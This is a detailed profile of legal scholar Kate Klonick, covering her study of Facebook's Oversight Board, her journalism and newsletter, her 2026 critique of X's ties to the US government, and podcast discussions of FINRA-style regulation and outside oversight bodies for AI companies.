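The sharpest dispute was over which cases the Board could hear. The charter let both the author of a post and a person who had reported it ask for review, so it seemed to cover posts that Facebook had left up. But the bylaws of January 2020 allowed users to appeal only against removals, and only Facebook could send the Board a case about a post left up. This was a serious gap, because people who complain about hate speech and disinformation mostly object that Facebook has done too little. "This is the opposite of what was promised," Evelyn Douek told the team at one meeting. In April 2021, the Board began to take users' appeals about posts left up, but Klonick had pointed out that any such extension needed Facebook's consent.

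The volume of appeals is a harder problem. Klonick calculated from Facebook's figures for two quarters of 2019 that about 170,000 posts a day stayed down after an internal appeal. If users took just one per cent of those to the Board, it would receive some 1,700 cases a day. Douek had already argued in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019) that the Board would hear too few cases to meet the demand for due process in individual decisions.

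Klonick replied that campaign groups could file many appeals against the same rule to improve their odds. She also thought the Board reduced the unfairness that the napalm photograph had exposed, because anyone could now apply to have a post restored. But at such odds few users will ever get a ruling, and the Board's effect on everyone else depends on whether Facebook takes its advice.

The Board's largest early test was the Trump case. Facebook suspended Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 and, two weeks later, asked the Board whether that decision was right. Harris's team and the trustees had argued internally that the Board would lose legitimacy if it never saw the case. In May the Board upheld the suspension but told Facebook it could not leave the suspension indefinite. The next day, the Washington Post ran an article by Klonick under a headline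 saying the Board was supposed to let Facebook off the hook and hadn't.

### How close is too close?

Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, declined to be considered for the Board. He told Klonick he worried that Facebook would use membership to co-opt academics who would otherwise criticise it. His worry was about members, but it also applies to a scholar who spends eighteen months with the people she is studying.

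Klonick's stated safeguards, besides the tapes and the missing agreement, included her funding. She wrote that she had never accepted payment, funding or support from Facebook, and that individual grants from the Knight Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Charles Koch Institute had paid for the project. Her 2025 CV dates the Koch grant to 2019–2022 and the other two to 2019–2025. The funders don't all share the same politics, which helps her claim to independence, although a study of a company regulating itself fits the Koch network's long-standing preference for private solutions over regulation.

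She also named Douek as her "external critic". Douek was critical, but she had also advised Facebook's team, so she was not a complete outsider. In the acknowledgments, Klonick thanks some thirty people who had commented on the work, including Feldman and Samples. Such lists are normal in law reviews, and this one at least shows readers whom she was talking to.

What she published is the best evidence that Facebook did not capture her. The New Yorker feature quotes a policy director joking about how many decisions the company would have to let the Board "win to make it legit". It reports that Nick Clegg, the executive supervising the team, was at first reluctant to give the Board sensitive topics. One Board member complained to her that some of the training material was "just P.R. crap from Facebook". She could not have learned any of this from the published charter and bylaws.

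The Yale article is gentler, perhaps partly because of Klonick's access. It names the employees and includes their long explanations of their choices. It mostly summarizes the critics, grouping them into pessimists, realists and optimists, because Klonick had gathered their comments at academic events whose rules barred her from naming anyone. The New Yorker article names its critics, including Julie Cohen of Georgetown, who calls the Board "a gigantic waste of time and money" and predicts that it will help Facebook avoid regulation.

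Some of the article's conclusions are also more favourable to the Board than its evidence warrants. Klonick found that the founding documents gave the Board "a robust level of intellectual independence", yet she had reported that Facebook was still helping to choose members past the point when it had planned to stop, and that this posed long-term risks. She called the Board's financial independence "meaningful", but Facebook was the sole donor and its gift would last only about six years. She was more sceptical about the Board's jurisdiction, because Facebook could block any change to it and rewrite the Community Standards that the Board had to apply.

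Later events gave some support to her view of the Board's independence. Facebook's staff stopped attending the Board's meetings after members complained. Samples said on the UCLA panel that his acquaintances at Facebook would no longer answer even factual questions and referred him to the Board's staff.

By autumn 2022, Klonick was defending the Board only modestly. She told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, in the interview *Big Speech and Free Expression*, that it had "tons of flaws" and was "just the least bad option by a lot of measures". She thought the Board had to be independent to serve even Facebook's purposes, because otherwise people would have dismissed it as a scapegoat. She did not recommend such a board for every platform, and thought it would be wrong for Reddit, which relies on volunteer moderators. But she wanted other companies to adopt the principle that outsiders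 should be able to see how a centralised platform operates and have some influence over it.

### Fellowships, and a book about Big Speech

The Board research made Klonick much in demand, and several institutions gave her affiliations alongside her job at St. John's. Since 2021 she has been a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

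In 2022–2023 she was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a temporary programme on how to improve the platforms. While there she moderated a live panel on *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to the Berkman Klein Center. The case raised the question of whether Section 230 protects a platform when its software recommends users' posts, which the Supreme Court did not decide. In the same year she held a distinguished fellowship for the study of "liberalism and a free society" at the Institute for Humane Studies, which supports research in the classical liberal tradition.

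She then went to Sciences Po in Paris on a Fulbright award for 2023–2024 to study two new European Union laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for platforms on illegal content, risk and transparency, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies may treat their competitors. She taught a course on the global governance of online speech in spring 2024 and organised a conference on the DSA and free expression that June.

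The year was connected to her earlier work because the DSA lets users take disputes with a platform to certified outside bodies. In October 2024 she took part in sessions on these bodies with the Irish media regulator and the European Commission. The DMA led her to study an American precedent, the conditions that regulators attached to the merger of AOL and Time Warner. Her CV lists a forthcoming case study of those conditions as a guide to making rival services work with one another.

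During most of these fellowships she was also developing a book, *Big Speech*. Klonick coined the phrase for the large platforms that people use to socialise, protest and talk to each other. In the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review interview, she gave YouTube, Twitch, Twitter and Facebook as examples. "Big Tech" is a broader label that includes companies selling phones, software or groceries. She argued that although the platforms make their money from advertising, people are upset about their "monopoly over the speech platform". A remedy aimed at the advertising market could therefore fail to address that complaint.

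This is slightly at odds with *The New Governors*, where she denied that any one platform had exclusive power over speech. She was writing about the First Amendment, so the two positions are compatible, but she needed to defend the word "monopoly" more than she did in the interview. She seemed to have doubts herself, saying in the same interview that breaking up the companies made less sense than it once had, because the market had already disrupted them, and that the unfairness in how they operate had remained.

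Klonick presented *Big Speech* at eleven institutions, from Stanford in May 2022 to Columbia in February 2025. Her earlier CV listed it as an article forthcoming in 2024. By August 2025, her CV listed it as a book manuscript due in 2026, with no publisher named.

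## What has she done as a journalist, and what does she say about AI?

The selected journalism on Klonick's 2025 CV includes nothing from before law school. The earliest item is a 2015 Vox article on why people respond badly to tragedies, a subject close to her work in psychology. From 2017 she wrote regularly for the New York Times, mostly about platforms.

### Reporting with a larger sample

In *A Manifesto*, a May 2019 essay for Lawfare, Klonick (2019) argued that reporters and law professors should study technology companies in much the same way, by collecting evidence before deciding what it proves. The essay was prompted by two journalists she admired losing their jobs. The Markup, a news site founded to do data-driven reporting, had fired its editor-in-chief, Julia Angwin, and Gizmodo had laid off Kashmir Hill, who covered privacy.

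Angwin had spent three years collecting data on the advertisements that Facebook showed people, and found that the company let advertisers exclude users by race. Facebook changed its policy. Hill had filled her home with internet-connected devices for a month, including a toothbrush, and worked with a colleague to show what data the devices sent to other companies. She later stopped using Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple, first one at a time and then all together. Angwin told Klonick that reporters used to think three quotes were enough, and that using a larger sample was one of the easiest ways to improve their work.

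Klonick thought legal scholars could learn from this. Law professors usually start with an argument about where the law should go, while scientists are supposed to make an argument only if the evidence points to one. She named Danielle Citron, Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman as legal scholars who already worked from evidence, but she wanted many more descriptions of what the companies do. Such work is slow and expensive, and she had paid for hers with grants, which she called rare for a legal academic.

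Angwin and Hill collected their evidence from outside, without needing the companies' help, while Klonick's interviews, and the time she was about to spend at Facebook headquarters, depended on people inside agreeing to talk. She did not discuss this difference, but she did mention another project, on virality, that used large data sets and was closer to Angwin's model. She later co-wrote a 2024 article in Science on how misinformation exploits outrage to spread.

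Two weeks before the manifesto, the New Yorker published her report on Facebook and the shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand. In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques there and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Techdirt's *Behind The Scenes Look At How Facebook Dealt With Christchurch Shooting* (2019) quotes her report at length. Facebook's moderators followed a three-step crisis protocol. In the first step, "understand", they could spend up to an hour gathering information. One of them, Jay, learned that the gunman had posted links to his own seventy-three-page manifesto and seemed to want the killings to go viral. Jay made himself watch the seventeen-minute video twice.

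Klonick explained the wait by comparing two earlier videos. In April 2017 a man in Cleveland shot and killed Robert Godwin and posted a video of the killing, which Facebook took two hours to remove. The video of Philando Castile's death, which she had used to open *The New Governors*, also showed the shooting of a Black man, but Facebook restored it because it drew attention to racism in the justice system. A reviewer following a simple rule against videos of shootings would have deleted both. Klonick's account treats the restoration as a judgment about the Castile video's meaning, although Facebook said at the time that the video had disappeared because of a technical glitch.

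The Christchurch video was harder to handle because many people shared it as news or to condemn the attack. Facebook deleted their posts too, for consistency and because New Zealand's government had asked it to. Users also cropped or blurred the video, sometimes by accident, so the altered copies no longer matched the hashes in Facebook's database. About twelve hours after the shooting, the company's American teams took over, and one employee tried matching the audio instead, since it was likely to stay the same from copy to copy. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first twenty-four hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so got onto the site before Facebook removed them, and the figures don't include the copies it missed.

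Techdirt treated the report as further proof that nobody can moderate well at this scale. Klonick's interviews show how few good options the moderators had once the video was out. They are less useful for judging Facebook's earlier decision to let almost anyone stream live, the kind of choice Evelyn Douek later said mattered most.

Klonick also wrote about moderation from the user's side. Twitter suspended her account in 2020, and that September she published an essay about it in the Atlantic, *What I Learned in Twitter Purgatory*. One suspension is far too small a sample by Angwin's standard, but it gave Klonick an experience that her sources inside the companies could not.

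### The Klonickles and In Lieu of Fun

Klonick's Substack newsletter, The Klonickles, mixes legal explainers, interviews and jokes. She published ten posts between late February and mid-May 2024, several timed to the Supreme Court's calendar. After the oral arguments in the NetChoice cases, she wrote "The Four Internet Analogies of the Apocalypse", which returned to the problem of comparing platforms with older things. The day before the argument in *Murthy v. Missouri*, she published a Q&A with Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press. The next day she reported on the hearing, which she found "refreshingly sane".

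In May 2024 she explained the new law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. On 17 January 2025, the day the Supreme Court upheld the law, she wrote a guide to the coming days and weeks. Eight days later she retold the story in a timeline and a limerick, and explained how she had won a bet on it.

The newsletter has never kept to a schedule. In March 2024 Klonick announced a news round-up, "The Too Long;Do Read", that would appear every Friday. By late April she was calling it monthly, and in May she said it would appear every few weeks. She then posted nothing until the TikTok ruling in January 2025. As of mid-November 2025, the limerick was her latest post.

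According to Klonick's Wikipedia entry, she launched the livestreamed talk show In Lieu of Fun in 2020. She co-hosted it with Benjamin Wittes, the editor in chief of Lawfare. She had already written for Lawfare and appeared on its podcasts, and she is now a senior editor there and hosts some of the podcasts.

### Platforms as instruments of the state

On 31 March 2026, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*, that US secretary of state Marco Rubio had sent a cable telling diplomats to use X, Elon Musk's platform, and to work with the military's psychological operations units. The next day, Klonick (2026) wrote in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* that such an endorsement would have been almost unthinkable until recently. Rubio also praised Community Notes, which lets X users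 add corrections to posts, and told embassies to recruit local influencers to carry American-funded messages in a way that felt local.

In *The New Governors*, Klonick had described the platform as a third party between the state and the speaker that could shield the speaker from a government. She now argued that X was no longer separate from the state. American companies had once resisted governments fairly often. Google redirected its Chinese search service to Hong Kong because it would not censor the results, and Twitter went to court over official demands for data. Klonick attributed this resistance to a business culture shaped by the First Amendment and to legal limits on how much American officials could pressure a platform.

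She dates the change to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. A public company must make disclosures to securities regulators, and its board answers to shareholders, who in Twitter's case worried about advertisers. Musk removed those pressures by taking the company private, and within months he dismantled the teams that looked for harassment and state-run influence campaigns. This left him free to promote or bury whatever he liked. In 2018 Klonick had complained that platforms considered their users' views mainly for the effect on advertising revenue, but by 2026 she counted advertisers among the safeguards that X had lost.

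The other half of her argument is that the Trump administration and technology companies exchanged favours. The administration defended the companies against foreign regulators, relaxed merger enforcement and arranged for American investors to take over TikTok. Technology executives donated to Trump's inauguration, and Facebook reportedly agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspension after the Capitol attack. Klonick also cites court documents in which she says Mark Zuckerberg and Musk discussed removing certain content from Meta's platforms while Musk was a federal employee. She points out that the same political coalition had brought *Murthy* to stop officials from coordinating with platforms.

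The cable is good evidence of what the government wants from X, but weaker evidence of what X does for the government, since diplomats can post on a platform without its owner's help. Klonick tries to support the second point by saying that X suspended or hid accounts critical of the administration. But she describes only "patterns consistent with discretionary enforcement" and gives no figures, although the claim needed data by the standard of her own manifesto.

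Klonick is also angry about American pressure on Europe. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told European allies that the Digital Services Act was incompatible with free speech, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission later repeated the criticism in Spain. Klonick called this an intervention "against the regulatory sovereignty of allied democracies". She also repeated critics' point that the European rules apply only inside Europe, to companies that choose to do business there.

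Here Klonick defends Europe's right to make rules for its own market more than the rules themselves, and she seems to have mixed feelings about the results. In May 2024, near the end of her Fulbright year in Paris, she wrote a newsletter post on why the European Union has no tech industry. Her CV also lists a forthcoming essay with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, *End Cookies Banners*, on the consent notices that European privacy law helped spread across the web.

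In a May 2026 episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast by Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026) discussed a related charge. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, thinks that a few technology companies have staged a "coup" against democratic government by taking over its functions. Klonick's article on X described nearly the reverse, a government using a company's platform for its own purposes.

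### A regulator for AI

Klonick ended the X article by asking whether any institution could still check this use of platforms. In August 2026, she asked guests on two podcasts similar questions about AI.

The first episode concerned a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, for an American-led body to set standards for the most advanced AI models. He based it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under government supervision. Bloomberg had reported that the White House was reviewing a version of the plan. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed the plan's weaknesses on *Lawfare Daily*. Klonick hosted, and her three guests had written a critique of the plan, so she spent much of the time asking questions or restating their points.

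One of the guests, Elham Tabassi, used to be chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency. She said that the science of testing AI is so unsettled that a regulator would have to develop its methods of measurement while using them. Klonick added that people measure what they know how to measure and then decide that whatever passes is safe.

Her example was thalidomide, a drug for nausea that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women around 1960. The women seemed well, and the severe birth defects appeared only months later. In hindsight, the testers should obviously have waited nine months, but Klonick said nobody knows "the obvious period of gestation" for AI. A model could pass every test and leave consumers and the national security agencies with false confidence.

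Klonick mentioned in passing that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety, and the delay kept the drug off the American market. She needed the power to withhold approval, but she didn't have to predict the harm. The analogy therefore favours a body that can hold back an AI model over one that only publishes test results.

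Klonick was also suspicious of FINRA. She had first heard of it through its failures in the 2008 financial crisis, when critics said it served the firms it was supposed to police. (FINRA was then a year old, so some of that blame belongs to the bodies that merged to form it.) She asked whether an AI regulator should limit the number of industry members or include people from outside the United States. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that limiting industry seats was not enough, because public members can have the same interests as the industry. Duffy wanted the people who write the safety standards to be separate from those who test models against them.

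The X article suggests another danger. If the government and the largest technology companies are exchanging favours, a regulator that the companies fund and the government supervises could lose its independence to either.

Klonick said that her instincts had changed on whether companies should publish the weights of their AI models. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. If a company publishes them, anyone can run the model and alter it. Klonick had favoured open access and open-source software for twenty years, and would once have supported open weights by reflex. Now she saw a difference between handing out library cards and passing a loaded gun around a group of friends, and said this put her in an uncomfortable position.

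She also worried that disclosure would show adversaries a powerful model's weaknesses. This differs from the loaded gun problem, in which an adversary uses the model to attack someone else. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, answered that a body like FINRA could assess what models are capable of, which would inform decisions about their spread but not solve the problem.

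### An Oversight Board for AI?

The second episode dealt with private oversight. In July 2026 two members of the Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), had offered the Board as an example to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They proposed outside bodies that would issue some binding decisions and publish their reasons. They wrote that the overseers should come from many parts of the world, control their own membership and have funding that the company cannot take back. The overseers should apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. The public should be able to see what they decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

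Yoshino and Lemos pointed to the Board's record of more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations, at least in part.

Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) tested the proposal on *Scaling Laws* in late August. Klonick, the guest co-host, spoke more favorably of the Board than in 2022, when she had called it the least bad option. She thought complaints that the Board takes so few cases were misguided, because many disputed decisions are plain errors that Facebook is happy to reverse.

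Klonick had not expected the Board's recommendations, which Meta is free to reject, to be so valuable. Around the Board's fifth anniversary, outside groups that had doubted it told her they loved it. Senior people at Meta had told her much the same, including some who had tried to stop the project while she was reporting on it from inside. She said the policy team liked the Board because it did "all this incredibly hard thinking for them". Yoshino agreed that the recommendations had done more than the binding decisions.

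Her evidence is private conversations with people she did not name, though few outsiders know as many of them. The executives may have come to like the Board because its advice is good, or just because the advice is easy to follow. Yoshino denied that the Board had served as Meta's "heat shield" and said he had seen no evidence that it had slowed regulation such as the Digital Services Act.

Klonick then asked Yoshino why an AI company would agree to any of this. Facebook had created the Board during a crisis, when it had little reputation left to lose. TikTok and a few people at YouTube had considered something similar, she said, but companies that looked into it decided their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was and they did not have to do the same. Yoshino feared that AI companies would also wait for a disaster.

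He added that other companies had refused to join the Board partly because Meta would get the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. This is a problem for his proposal with Lemos, because the openness they want from an AI board would give other companies a reason not to help pay for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already has an outside body of another kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and directors it appointed now form a majority of Anthropic's board. Yoshino and Lemos called the trust innovative but objected that its governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve for only one year and that shareholders can override it.

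Klonick said the Oversight Board is about users and their right to speak, while a benefit trust acts on the corporation itself, close to its finances, and is concerned with "the safety of humanity". That ought to give the trust more power, but she wondered whether anybody could enforce a company's promise to serve the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The employees revolted, Altman returned within days and most of the directors left. Klonick asked Yoshino what made a benefit trust better than any other corporate board that has to weigh a mission against its shareholders' interests.

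A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, which had no trust like Anthropic's, so the episode can't show how Anthropic's would perform. But it does show that directors with the legal power to dismiss an executive may fail to make the dismissal last. Yoshino shared her hesitation about the trust, mainly because its documents are secret. The safeguards that he and Lemos recommend, such as fixed terms and irrevocable funding, protect overseers from retaliation but don't settle who would act if a company refused to obey.

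According to Yoshino, Meta has always complied when the Oversight Board ordered it to remove or restore a post. It took down a video of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, even though he might have responded by expelling Facebook from the country.

Klonick also has a paper in progress, *Selecting for Oversight*, with Kevin Frazier, the podcast's regular host and a fellow senior editor at Lawfare. Her August 2024 CV listed it as forthcoming that year, and her CV a year later listed it for 2026. Neither CV describes the paper, but the title suggests that it is about how to choose the members of oversight bodies, a process she had watched at Facebook's workshops.
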